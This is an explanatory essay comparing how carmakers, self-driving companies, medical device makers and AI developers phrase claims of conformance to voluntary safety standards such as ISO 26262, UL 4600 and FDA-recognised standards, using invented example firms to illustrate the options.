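# Why companies avoid formal claims of conformance to voluntary safety standards

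## What is a formal claim of conformance?

A formal claim of conformance is a statement by a company or an outside body that a particular product, process or organisation meets every applicable requirement of a particular standard. A voluntary safety standard describes how to make a type of product acceptably safe, or how to run the work that produces it. Companies, engineers and other experts write these standards, and no law obliges a company to follow one unless a regulator adopts it. Companies that build cars, medical devices and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say publicly that they follow a standard, draw on it or align with it, but these statements are weaker than a formal claim. Formal claims are routine in some industries and rare in others, even among companies that often mention standards.

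### Who writes a standard, and when it binds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft a standard, and the national bodies vote on it. ISO publishes the standard only if at least 75% of those voting approve, according to the foreword of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011). Other publishers use smaller panels. Thirty-one experts voted on UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) lists Argo AI, Aurora, Uber, Nissan and Intel among their employers, along with an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation. Several of the companies that must decide whether to claim conformance therefore helped write the standard and should know what it contains.

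A standard has no legal force of its own, but legislation or a contract can create an obligation by referring to it, according to the drafting rules ISO/IEC issued in 2018 (the IEC is ISO's sister body for electrical technology). For example, the US federal regulator of workplace safety recognises private testing laboratories only if they comply with two ISO/IEC standards, as Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Similarly, a carmaker can make a standard compulsory for its brake supplier by writing it into the purchase contract, even though the standard remains optional for the carmaker.

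Under the drafting rules, a requirement uses "shall" and sets criteria that someone can verify objectively, while a recommendation uses "should" and leaves the choice open. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion. ISO and the IEC thus write their standards so that, in principle, a claim of conformance can be shown to be true or false.

### Products, processes and management systems

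How easily an outsider can check a claim of conformance depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a product standard for a water pipe, which might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it. Anyone can buy the pipe and run the test.

A process standard covers how engineers work, including which hazards they look for, who reviews the design and what they write down. A buyer can't tell from a car whether the hazard analysis came before or after the design, because the evidence is in the company's files. Management-system standards are even further removed from the product, since they cover how an organisation runs itself. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. A company can hold an ISO 9001 certificate and still sell a dangerous brake, because the auditors check how the company manages quality and don't test the brake.

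Safety standards for complex electronics rely heavily on requirements for the development process. ISO (2018) describes two kinds of requirement in the management part of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Some concern the technical content of the product, and others concern the development process and are meant to demonstrate the organisation's capability. To judge conformance with much of such a standard, an outsider needs either access to the company's files or a reason to trust someone who has seen them.

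### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for this field, classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the company examines its own product or work. An audit by a hired consultant is still first-party if the company controls it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result, as when a carmaker audits a supplier. ISO/IEC also put consumer organisations and regulators that enforce consumer protection law in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result.

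A formal claim of conformance is a statement that a company meets a set of requirements, issued after someone has assessed the evidence and decided that it is good enough. An audit alone is not a claim, because it compares evidence with requirements set in advance and can find that the company fails many of them. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if a third party does. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, ISO does not provide certification itself, so a company that calls itself "ISO-certified" holds a certificate from another body.

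According to Carnahan and Phelps, people generally accept a company's declaration about its own product when the risk from a non-conforming product is low, the supplier faces suitable penalties for selling one, or someone can get it off the market. The last two conditions suggest that a declaration gets much of its value from what happens to a company that signs a false one.

### One piece of work in five sentences

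Norvane, an invented company, makes an electronic brake controller called the B2 for delivery vans. Its engineers followed the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and met all but two of the applicable requirements. For those two, they wrote down why they thought the shortfall was acceptable, and an independent assessor evaluated their reasoning and agreed. Norvane can describe this work publicly in any of the following ways.

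| What Norvane publishes | Kind of statement | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes first in everything we build." | Silence about the standard | Nothing |
| "Our engineering process draws on ISO 26262." | Alignment claim | Hardly anything; the sentence would be true if Norvane had used one chapter |
| "In March an outside auditor examined our software testing against Part 6 of ISO 26262:2018." | Third-party audit of one process | Whether the audit took place and, with the report in hand, what the auditor found; nothing about the hardware or the finished B2 |
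| "We declare that the B2, release 4.1, conforms to ISO 26262:2018, with the two deviations listed below." | Declaration of conformity | Who signed, and for which product; with access to Norvane's files, each requirement in turn |
| "Certificate 0417, from an accredited certification body, confirms that the B2, release 4.1, meets ISO 26262:2018." | Certification | Whether the issuer stands by the certificate, what it covers and whether it is still in force; the evidence itself usually stays private |

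The engineering is the same in every row, but Norvane's risk of being wrong differs. A single missing test record could make the declaration false, while it is hard to imagine a discovery about the B2 that would falsify the sentence about drawing on ISO 26262.

A claim is checkable when it names the standard and edition, the product or process, and any deviations, so that an outsider with access could determine whether it is true. The edition matters because standards change. ISO 26262 has had two editions, and the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) marks the current one for revision, so a claim that names only "ISO 26262" is ambiguous or soon will be.

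Listing deviations in a declaration matters because a company can claim compliance with ISO 26262 (the standard's word for conformance) without meeting every requirement. The company may show, by tailoring the safety work to the project, that a requirement does not apply. It may also give a rationale for not meeting a requirement, provided that someone has evaluated that rationale as the standard prescribes. Norvane could therefore have left its two deviations out of its declaration and still complied. Allowing these exceptions is sensible engineering practice, but an outsider who reads only a claim of compliance cannot tell whether the company met every requirement or used the exceptions for a dozen of them.

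A certificate is not always worth more than a declaration. A certificate that covered only Norvane's quality management would give a van buyer less information about the B2 than the declaration does. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw a certificate when the product no longer meets the requirements, but the press release that announced it may stay online for years.

### Three standards and a framework

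ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems in production road vehicles malfunction. Engineers identify the hazards and assign integrity levels from A to D, and the level determines how rigorous the later work must be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 required methods in the standard's part on software alone.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that remain when nothing has failed. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard is closely tied to ISO 26262 and mostly refers back to it for evaluating risk.

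ANSI/UL 4600, an American National Standard, applies to products that operate without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL, the publisher, prescribes the topics that the argument must address but sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A company that conforms has therefore made its argument properly, but a reader has to read the argument itself to judge how safe the company's vehicles are.

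A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks name capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the developer will apply once a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

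### Rules that a company writes for itself

A company writes the frontier safety framework that binds it. No standards committee drafts the framework, and no national bodies vote on it. A company that conforms to its framework is therefore following its own rules, which is a different achievement from meeting a standard that others helped write.

A developer's own safety rules may be weak. In a passage quoted by METR, xAI says its framework outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". A company cannot break a rule that only says what it may do. OpenAI's wording is firmer. It says it does not deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". But ISO and the IEC forbid their drafters to use words like "sufficiently" in a requirement, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. UL 4600 also leaves the acceptable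 level of risk open, but a panel drawn from many organisations set the standard's list of topics, and no single developer can remove a topic because a test went badly.

All twelve frameworks also provide for updates. This is reasonable, since developers are still learning what their models can do, and publishers of ordinary standards revise their texts too. But an AI developer controls its own framework, as a carmaker does not control ISO 26262. If the developer is about to miss a requirement, it can amend the framework and then truthfully report that it conforms.

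Claims about frameworks are hard to compare for the same reason. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks contain no capability thresholds and four contain no conditions for halting development, so two developers can each say "we follow our framework" and have promised quite different things. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes the promise legally binding, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

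### What silence can mean

When a company makes no checkable claim, an outsider would like to know whether the company is hiding non-conformance and whether companies that do conform also stay quiet.

A company that fails a requirement has an obvious reason to prefer loose wording, but a company can also conform fully to UL 4600 without saying so publicly. According to Mobility Engineering, conformance requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be an employee, and the company receives no special certificate and need not announce the result. Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that once the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the developer need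 not show the safety case to anyone outside the company, and that the assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the case. A company's web page about safety therefore may not show whether it conforms to UL 4600.

So we can't answer either question from silence alone, and the answers matter because they point to different remedies. If the silent companies are mostly those that fail to conform, a rule requiring checkable claims would expose the failures. If companies that conform are silent too, making a claim must harm them or bring them no benefit, and a regulator would do better to find out why before requiring one. Carmakers and self-driving companies mostly keep to the looser wording, but makers of medical devices sign declarations of conformity for the US Food and Drug Administration, so the reluctance is not universal.

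## What do carmakers and self-driving companies claim?

In 2021 Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, looked for a carmaker that had plainly stated that one of its vehicles conformed to ISO 26262. Koopman found none, and asked readers to send in any such statement, promising to publish a link to it. The closest was the Chinese carmaker GWM, which seemed to conform to the chapters on process but not yet to those on hardware and software design.

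Koopman searched alone and looked only at public statements, so he may have missed claims that carmakers make privately to regulators or business partners. But he sits on the US voting committees for these standards and knows where to look, and any carmaker with a good counterexample had a reason to send it in.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant reported in 2025 that no manufacturer of self-driving vehicles had publicly committed to conform to any of the main safety standards, although the manufacturers spoke well of the standards and their experts had helped write them. Marchant contrasts these with technical compatibility standards, which companies adopt because their products would otherwise not work with anyone else's. Adopting a safety standard brings extra work and legal responsibility without a comparable reward.

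In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust: The Impact of Failures to Comply with Standards* (2022), Widen and Koopman argue that the industry cultivates public trust so that it can manage testing and deployment without interference from regulators, but that its conduct has caused concern instead.

Two of these three accounts come from Koopman, who has a professional interest in seeing companies adopt UL 4600. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee, "I am the primary author of the UL 4600 standard". Anyone can check Koopman's reports of companies' wording, but Koopman's views about their motives need more caution.

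### "In the spirit of" a standard

Some self-driving companies say they work "in the spirit of" ISO 26262. According to Koopman, they justify the phrase by saying they might need to deviate from the standard, but he had not heard one concrete example of such a deviation at any of the many standards meetings he attended. Since the standards already allow reviewed deviations, a company that really followed the spirit of ISO 26262 could claim conformance to it.

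Koopman suggests that companies may use the phrase anyway because they want room to cut corners when money or time runs short, or because their lawyers see no reason to commit them to something nobody requires. Koopman finds the lawyers' position understandable, but objects that it gives cover to companies that do cut corners.

Koopman's argument shows that companies don't need the phrase "in the spirit of", but it doesn't explain why they use it. Both explanations are conjecture, and there is at least one more. A company might do sound engineering without recording each deviation from the standard and having someone evaluate it. That company could not truthfully claim conformance, but "in the spirit of" would fairly describe what it had done.

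### What outside auditors have confirmed

Since 2024, several self-driving companies have hired outside auditors and announced the results. If the industry has begun to make formal claims of conformance, they are most likely to appear in these announcements.

In November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced that the testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme "satisfies the rigorous requirements" of ISO 15026-2, an international standard on systems and software assurance, and follows all the guidance on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within the engineering society SAE. The word "satisfies" makes this a firm claim, and Waymo names the standard, the assessor and what was assessed.

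TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's procedure for producing and managing a safety case. The auditors reviewed the company's policies on writing claims and identifying evidence, and interviewed staff to see whether they applied them. In its announcement, Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD judged whether the evidence shows the cars to be safe, and it does not mention ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. The absence of UL 4600 is surprising because Waymo calls ISO 15026-2 and the AVSC guidance, taken together, the leading industry standards for assessing and managing safety cases. The omission isn't evidence that Waymo falls short of UL 4600, since a company can conform to that standard without telling anyone.

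TÜV SÜD has audited two narrower parts of Waymo's operations. It spent several days observing the remote-assistance staff, who give the cars extra information in confusing situations, and confirmed that Waymo follows the AVSC's best practice for that work. A year earlier, it had reviewed Waymo's programme for emergency responders, which Waymo (2024) called the first in the industry "to be validated according to industry best practices by a third-party". In that announcement, Waymo's Francesca Favarò said the company had spent years "informing industry best practices", so Waymo has had some influence on the kind of best practices TÜV SÜD used to assess it.

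Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses different verbs for different standards. In 2024 TÜV SÜD audited its safety management system, the company-wide procedures for finding safety risks and deciding what to do about them. The audit was based on an AVSC report on such systems, and Aurora quoted a TÜV SÜD director as saying that the company had "consistently implemented" the report. In its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora uses a stronger verb, writing that the system "conforms with" the AVSC report. This is close to a formal claim of conformance, and an outside audit supports it, but it covers how Aurora manages safety, not whether a truck meets a standard.

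Elsewhere in the same report, Aurora describes safety processes "drawing from" ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It lists UL 4600 among standards "applicable to self-driving technology", which doesn't commit Aurora to following it. Aurora also writes that it has "internally assessed its conformance" to standards and best practices from SAE, the AVSC and others, but it doesn't give the result there. The company used "conforms with" for a guideline on management but "drawing from" for the two ISO standards, which cover electronic faults and driving behaviour. I doubt that the difference in wording was careless.

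The announcement closest to a claim of conformance to the main standards came in June 2026, when Edge Case, a safety consultancy in Pittsburgh, reported on its three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. Edge Case assessed the safety case against UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and a list of federal safety topics. It reviewed the structure of the whole argument and checked a sample of claims that it selected itself. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, actively maintained and "substantively aligned with industry best practices".

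Edge Case names UL 4600 and ISO 26262 when it describes its method, but not when it gives its result. A hurried reader could conclude that Edge Case found Aurora to conform to UL 4600, but Edge Case does not say so. The word "substantively" allows for gaps, and the announcement lists none. Unfamiliarity with UL 4600 is very unlikely to explain the vague wording, since Waymo (2020) credits Edge Case Research, as the firm was then called, with producing the standard together with UL.

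Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case discloses this at the end of its announcement and says that Urmson has no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result. Koopman says UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest and, for life-critical systems, requires an outside body to accredit their independence. Edge Case's announcement doesn't mention accreditation. The board seat doesn't show that the audit was lenient, but an outside audit is valued because it lets people avoid relying on a company's own assurances, and they still have to trust Edge Case that Urmson wasn't involved.

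Gatik, which runs self-driving delivery trucks for retailers, has also hired TÜV SÜD. Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* reports that the auditors found "substantial rigor and compliance". The compliance was with TÜV SÜD's own Autonomous Vehicle Conformity Framework. Gatik's internal framework includes conformity of its safety case to UL 4600, but the article reports no finding by TÜV SÜD that Gatik has achieved this.

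### What companies write about themselves

Many self-driving companies also publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, which describes how they handle twelve safety topics chosen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA lists 26 companies in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index, but not Tesla, and warns that a listing is not an endorsement. It has removed another nine links, including those of Argo AI and Uber, because they no longer worked.

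*Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), from the Hyundai-backed robotaxi company Motional, names ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 and states that the company "considers and utilizes relevant elements" of them. Motional decides which elements are relevant and does not list them, so the statement would be true even if the company used very little of each standard. Motional also describes a "tailored application" of the three standards. A company can tailor ISO 26262 and still claim conformance if it follows the standard's rules for tailoring, but Motional does not say whether it followed them. In a disclaimer at the front, Motional adds that the document "may not fully align with current practices".

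Motional is much firmer about its compliance with federal law. It describes its robotaxi as "certified to applicable FMVSS and EPA standards". The FMVSS, or Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, set compulsory minimums for things like brakes, lights and airbags. Waymo made the same kind of claim when it was still part of Google. It built 61 small self-driving cars and certified those it used on public roads as compliant with the federal standard for low-speed vehicles.

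These companies are therefore willing to make formal claims when the law requires them, which fits Koopman's suggestion about lawyers. But the federal standards, unlike ISO 26262, are also built around physical tests that a vehicle passes or fails, so a manufacturer can know before signing whether the claim is true. Companies may use firm wording here because they must or because the claim is easier to test, and the contrast doesn't show which.

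| Company and year | Standard or guidance | Exact wording | What the wording covers | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | ISO 21448 (2019 version) | "consistent with, but not dependent on" | Safety analyses | Waymo |
| Waymo, 2025 | ISO 15026-2 | "satisfies" | Safety case programme | TÜV SÜD |
| Waymo, 2025 | AVSC best practice on remote assistance | "adherence" | Remote-assistance policies and practices | TÜV SÜD |
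| Aurora, 2025 | AVSC report on safety management systems | "conforms with" | Safety management system | Aurora, after a TÜV SÜD audit |
| Aurora, 2025 | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | "drawing from" | Behavioural safety processes | Aurora |
| Aurora, 2026 | "Industry best practices", after a review against UL 4600, ISO 26262 and others | "substantively aligned with" | Safety case: its whole structure and a sample of claims | Edge Case |
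| Gatik | TÜV SÜD's own framework | "substantial rigor and compliance" | Safety case and functional safety methods | TÜV SÜD, according to Automated Warehouse |
| Motional, 2026 | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | "considers and utilizes relevant elements of" | Approach to vehicle safety | Motional |
| Motional, 2026 | Federal vehicle standards | "certified to" | The robotaxi itself | The manufacturer |

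Apart from the claim about federal law, the firmest verbs appear in claims about documents on management and process. No company or assessor in the table states that a particular vehicle or driving system meets ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. These later statements are consistent with Marchant's finding, at least for these four companies.

### Why suppliers hold certificates and vehicle makers do not

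Makers of chips, sensors and operating systems often advertise ISO 26262 certificates. Koopman notes that suppliers often follow safety standards if the carmaker pays for it. Suppliers probably make formal claims more often than carmakers because they sell to different buyers and their certificates have to cover different things.

A carmaker that doesn't claim conformance to ISO 26262 probably loses no sales, because it sells to the public and hardly any car buyers ask about the standard. A supplier that refuses to get a certificate may lose orders, since it sells to engineers, who can read a certificate and reject a part that lacks one.

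A component is also easier to certify. A brake controller, for example, has a specification and clear boundaries. Its supplier can develop it under ISO 26262 without knowing which vehicle it will go into, as long as the supplier documents its assumptions about how the carmaker will use it. The carmaker then has to show that the assumptions for this and every other part hold in the finished vehicle. A car built from certified parts can still be dangerous if the parts interact badly. Self-driving software also changes often, so a certificate for one release might be weak evidence about the next. Slides by Victor (2021), of Waymo, show the company making a safety determination before it deploys a new software release.

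Self-driving truck companies sell to businesses, so they offer a rough test of the explanation about buyers. Gatik's customers include some of the largest shippers in North America. Its head of safety, Adam Campbell, told Automated Warehouse that nobody had required the company's audit and that "it's what our customers want". Aurora also sells to freight companies and has commissioned two audits. But Waymo carries ordinary passengers and has hired auditors too, so demand from business customers can't be the whole explanation.

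### The industry's reasons

One reason companies give for not relying on the standards is that they fit self-driving vehicles poorly. In 2020, Waymo credited ISO 26262 with "significant insights" but called its principles "not a perfect fit for a Level 4 ADS", meaning a system that drives without any human backup under defined conditions. Waymo thought that studying how systems interact might be more useful than analysing items one by one, and it wanted a special focus on the variety of conditions a car will meet on the road. It also pointed out that the 2019 version of ISO 21448 was designed for driver assistance and warned that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, says that engineers developed the traditional vehicle standards for rule-based software, while an AI system may give different outputs for the same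 input.

Koopman replies that a self-driving car still has motors, brakes and computer hardware, and that ISO 26262 applies to all of them. Koopman also says that ISO 21448 covers self-driving vehicles and that UL 4600 exists specifically for them. This is a good answer for most of the vehicle. A company could claim conformance for the braking system and the computers, and state that the claim excludes the machine-learned software.

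The reply is weaker for the machine-learned software that does the driving, which Koopman concedes is outside the natural scope of ISO 26262. For that software, Koopman relies on ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Waymo's complaint about ISO 21448 was accurate for the version it cited, but it applies less to a later edition that covers self-driving vehicles. Koopman also defends the standards as flexible, but if nearly any sensible design can conform to UL 4600, a claim of conformance is weaker evidence that the design is safe.

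Waymo was also in a position to help make the standards fit its vehicles. Victor says the company took part in revisions of ISO 26262 and in more than 20 working groups or committees. It couldn't rewrite an international standard alone, but it could have published a list of the requirements that don't work for its vehicles. Such a list would answer Koopman's complaint that nobody ever gives an example.

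Companies also argue that there are many standards and none is sufficient alone. Waymo wrote that "no single safety methodology is sufficiently holistic" and none of the available approaches settles how safe is safe enough. Nat Beuse, then at Uber's self-driving unit and now Aurora's chief safety officer, told Mobility Engineering in 2020 that a developer has to "ingest all of that" and work out how it applies to the product.

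Koopman answers that nobody who knows standards expects to use only one. The committee for UL 4600 included experts on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and the three standards fit together. I think Koopman is right that this reason doesn't justify silence, because a company can truthfully say whether it meets a standard even if that standard isn't sufficient for safety. But a company that wants to make a complete claim still has to do the work of supporting several claims at once. Conforming to all three standards also wouldn't answer Waymo's question about how safe is safe enough, since UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk.

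A third reason companies give is that their internal rules are better. Waymo wrote in 2020 that it "relies on our own combination of methodologies". Koopman replies that rules stricter than the industry's should make conformance easy, and that a company that finds the industry's standards too expensive probably doesn't have stricter rules. Outsiders cannot compare the internal rules with the industry's standards while the internal rules stay private. Koopman also speculates that some internal rules are "superior" only in that they let the company cut corners.

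This reply doesn't address the difference between doing the work and proving it to someone else. A company may test its brakes more thoroughly than ISO 26262 requires and still lack the records an assessor would ask for. Gatik's engineers had to translate their results into a form auditors could read, which Campbell called "quite an exercise". Stricter internal rules would not have spared them that work. But a company that believes its rules are better could publish them, thereby making a claim that others could examine.

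The industry's position in Washington is now closer to Koopman's than these exchanges suggest. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, spoke for a trade association whose members include Waymo, Aurora, Gatik and Motional. He asked Congress to require every company that deploys self-driving vehicles commercially to write a safety case and provide it on request. Manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles. Koopman had also proposed self-certification in 2023, but to named standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. On standards, Farrah asked only that existing standards bodies inform the rule, so a company could comply without stating that it meets any standard.

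## Why do medical device makers declare conformity to some standards and only cite others?

US medical device makers seem to declare conformity to a standard when they meet every requirement and the declaration saves them paperwork. When they have departed from the standard, or a declaration would save little paperwork, they only cite it. The rules strongly support this explanation, although there are few figures to test it against.

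Before selling most new moderate- or high-risk devices, a company must send evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In that application, it can either sign a declaration of conformity to a voluntary standard or make "general use" of the standard, which means following all or part of it without declaring conformity. A device maker that chooses general use usually has to submit more evidence than one that signs a declaration. Self-driving companies face a similar choice between a formal claim and an alignment claim, but they can write "drawing from ISO 26262" without submitting extra evidence.

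### How the FDA recognises a standard

A company can declare conformity to a standard only if the FDA has recognised it. Congress set up this system in 1997 by adding section 514(c) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates devices. Under that section (*§ 360d. Performance standards* in the U.S. Code), anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard from a national or international standards body. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to recognise all, part or none of the standard, and must publish its reasons.

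FDA staff also sit on many of the committees that write the standards. At the FDA's *Public Workshop* on consensus standards in December 2022, Terry Woods, chief engineer of the agency's standards programme, said that about 400 staff took part in more than 600 committees and working groups. The FDA recognised more than 1,400 standards at the time.

The FDA recognises a particular edition of a standard, and sometimes only certain clauses of it. When it recognises a new edition, it usually accepts declarations of conformity to the old one until a set date. A company that tested its device against the old edition but applies after that date can no longer declare conformity to that edition.

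### What a declaration contains and what it saves

The FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), its guidance for companies and its reviewers, lists eight elements of a declaration of conformity. The company gives its name and address, identifies the device down to the model number, and states that the device conforms. It lists each standard with its FDA recognition number and any options the company selected. The declaration also includes the date and place, the signature, name and job of the person responsible, and any limits on its validity, such as what the company tested.

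The recognition number identifies the edition, so a reader knows which text the company claims to meet. The company may base the declaration on its own tests or on those of a laboratory it hires. It must finish the testing before it applies, and it can't declare conformity based on a promise to conform later.

The company also may not deviate from the standard, however good its reasons are. ISO 26262 is more lenient, since it allows reviewed deviations.

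The paperwork a declaration saves depends on how precisely the standard defines the test. The table combines the FDA guidance with Woods's explanation at the workshop.

| What the standard contains | Complete test report? | Other supporting documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Design requirements | No | No |
| A test method and pass/fail criteria | No | No |
| A test method but no criteria | No | The criteria the company used and a summary of the results |
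| Criteria but no test method | No | The methods the company chose, and why |
| Neither | Yes | The complete report serves as the support |
| Anything, if the company chooses general use | Yes | The basis for using the standard and the data behind it |

The saving is largest for a standard with one test and one pass mark, like the water-pipe example, and much smaller for standards about process. The FDA gives the example of ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices. It groups ISO 14971 with standards too general for a reviewer to judge conformity without seeing the underlying documents. A company that declares conformity to such a standard should still send a summary of its test results.

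Under section 514(c), the FDA must accept a declaration of conformity unless the data submitted do not demonstrate conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. Even where a declaration needs no supporting documents, the FDA may ask for the data behind it at any time. The company must keep those data for two years after the FDA classifies or approves the device, or for the device's expected life if that is longer.

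A valid declaration also doesn't guarantee permission to sell a device. Most standards cover only part of what the FDA needs to know, and the rest may require animal tests or clinical studies.

### The price of a false declaration

U.S. law prohibits a company from falsifying a declaration of conformity, or from failing or refusing to provide the data behind it when the FDA asks (21 U.S.C. 331(x)).

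The device itself is also legally "adulterated" if a company declares that it conforms to a recognised standard and it fails to conform in any respect. Shipping an adulterated device across state lines is another prohibited act. According to the FDA, a company also breaks the law if it falsifies a declaration to get a device cleared or approved, even unintentionally.

Under *21 U.S.C. § 333. Penalties*, a prohibited act can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum rises to three years and $10,000 for someone who intended to defraud or mislead, or who has an earlier conviction. Those fines are small for a device maker, but the loss from no longer being allowed to sell the device might not be. The FDA's guidance gives no examples of enforcement, so it is hard to tell how great the risk is in practice.

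General use also carries legal risk, because a company may not submit a required report that is false or misleading "in any material respect". But a company that chooses general use can truthfully report that it does not meet one of the standard's clauses. The same gap would make a signed declaration of conformity false, even if the gap was too small to affect safety.

The rule on adulterated devices also covers any device that a company represents as conforming to a recognised standard, even without a signed declaration. A company that chose general use because its device did not meet a clause would therefore be unwise to write on its website that the device "meets" the standard, and looser wording would be more accurate.

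### A monitor that misses one clause

Ostrell, an invented company, makes a bedside monitor with software that sounds an alarm when a patient's breathing slows. Ostrell wants to use two recognised standards in its application. One covers electrical safety and, we'll assume, sets both the tests and the pass marks. The other, IEC 62304, covers the processes for developing and maintaining medical software.

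The monitor passes every electrical test. Ostrell's engineers also met all of IEC 62304 except one clause on testing individual pieces of software. Two pieces can't run separately, so the engineers tested them only as part of the whole system.

Ostrell would declare conformity to the electrical standard. The declaration would be true, and it would spare the company from sending any test reports. The FDA could still ask for the data, which Ostrell has on file.

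Ostrell can't declare conformity to IEC 62304. It might try listing the missed clause among the limits on the declaration, but the reviewer has to check that the company didn't deviate from the standard's requirements. If the FDA had recognised only part of the standard, and the missed clause lay outside that part, Ostrell could probably still declare. As things stand, it can redesign the software so that the two pieces can run separately, or choose general use.

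I think Ostrell would choose general use. A redesign might delay the monitor by months and would bring little benefit, because IEC 62304 is a process standard and the FDA would probably want supporting documents even with a declaration. Under general use, Ostrell would name the clause, explain how it tested the two pieces, and send the records. If the engineers had only forgotten an afternoon's test, running it and signing the declaration would make more sense.

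The company would therefore declare conformity to one standard and only cite another in the same application, without hiding anything from the FDA. An outsider who saw only that Ostrell "used" IEC 62304 might suspect evasion, but the FDA reviewer would know exactly which clause the company had not met.

### How often companies use each option

The FDA does not appear to publish counts of declarations of conformity and general uses of standards. This is a serious gap, because they would show how many companies make a formal claim when they have a good reason to.

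Most devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Woods told the workshop that an internal FDA study found that the average 510(k) cites seven standards. The agency received 4,151 of these applications in fiscal year 2025, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. If the average still holds, companies cite standards about 29,000 times a year in 510(k)s alone. Nobody outside the FDA can tell how many of those citations are declarations of conformity.

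The FDA introduced the abbreviated 510(k) in 1998 as a type of application for companies that rely on recognised standards, FDA guidance or special rules for a type of device. Chen (2026), in *FDA 510(k) Clearance Trends 1995-2026*, counted applications of each type in the FDA's public database and found that the abbreviated type fell from 4% of clearances in 2005–2009 to about 1% in 2025–2026, or roughly 30 a year.

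These figures show that a special route for applications built on standards did not become popular, but not that companies have stopped declaring conformity. A company can include a declaration in any type of 510(k), and Chen attributes the decline partly to a newer route based on performance criteria.

*Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), an introduction to the FDA guidance by the software company Innolitics, describes declarations of conformity to IEC 62304 as "increasingly common". It gives no numbers, and Innolitics has an interest in the standard's popularity because it sells software development that follows IEC 62304. Still, the description is weak evidence that some makers will declare conformity to a process standard even though they save less by doing so.

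### Why companies choose general use

The FDA gives three possible reasons for general use, in which a company cites a standard without declaring conformity to it. The company may have changed the standard's method to suit its device. It may have used a standard that the FDA has not recognised. Or it may have "chosen to use a recognized consensus standard without submitting" a declaration, which doesn't explain why it made that choice.

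The easiest reason to understand is that the company has changed the standard's test method. At the FDA workshop, a participant asked what to do when a standard's method isn't feasible for a device and the company develops its own test with the same pass mark. Scott Colburn, who directed the standards programme, called this a deviation and recommended general use, which means citing the standard without declaring conformity to it. The participant didn't name a device, but explained what would change and why in more detail than Koopman heard from self-driving companies.

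Some companies have no recognised standard to declare against. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review analysed the FDA's database in September 2024 and concluded that the agency was not investing enough in recognising standards for digital health and AI. A company that builds a digital health or AI device may follow a relevant standard closely and still be unable to sign a declaration of conformity to it.

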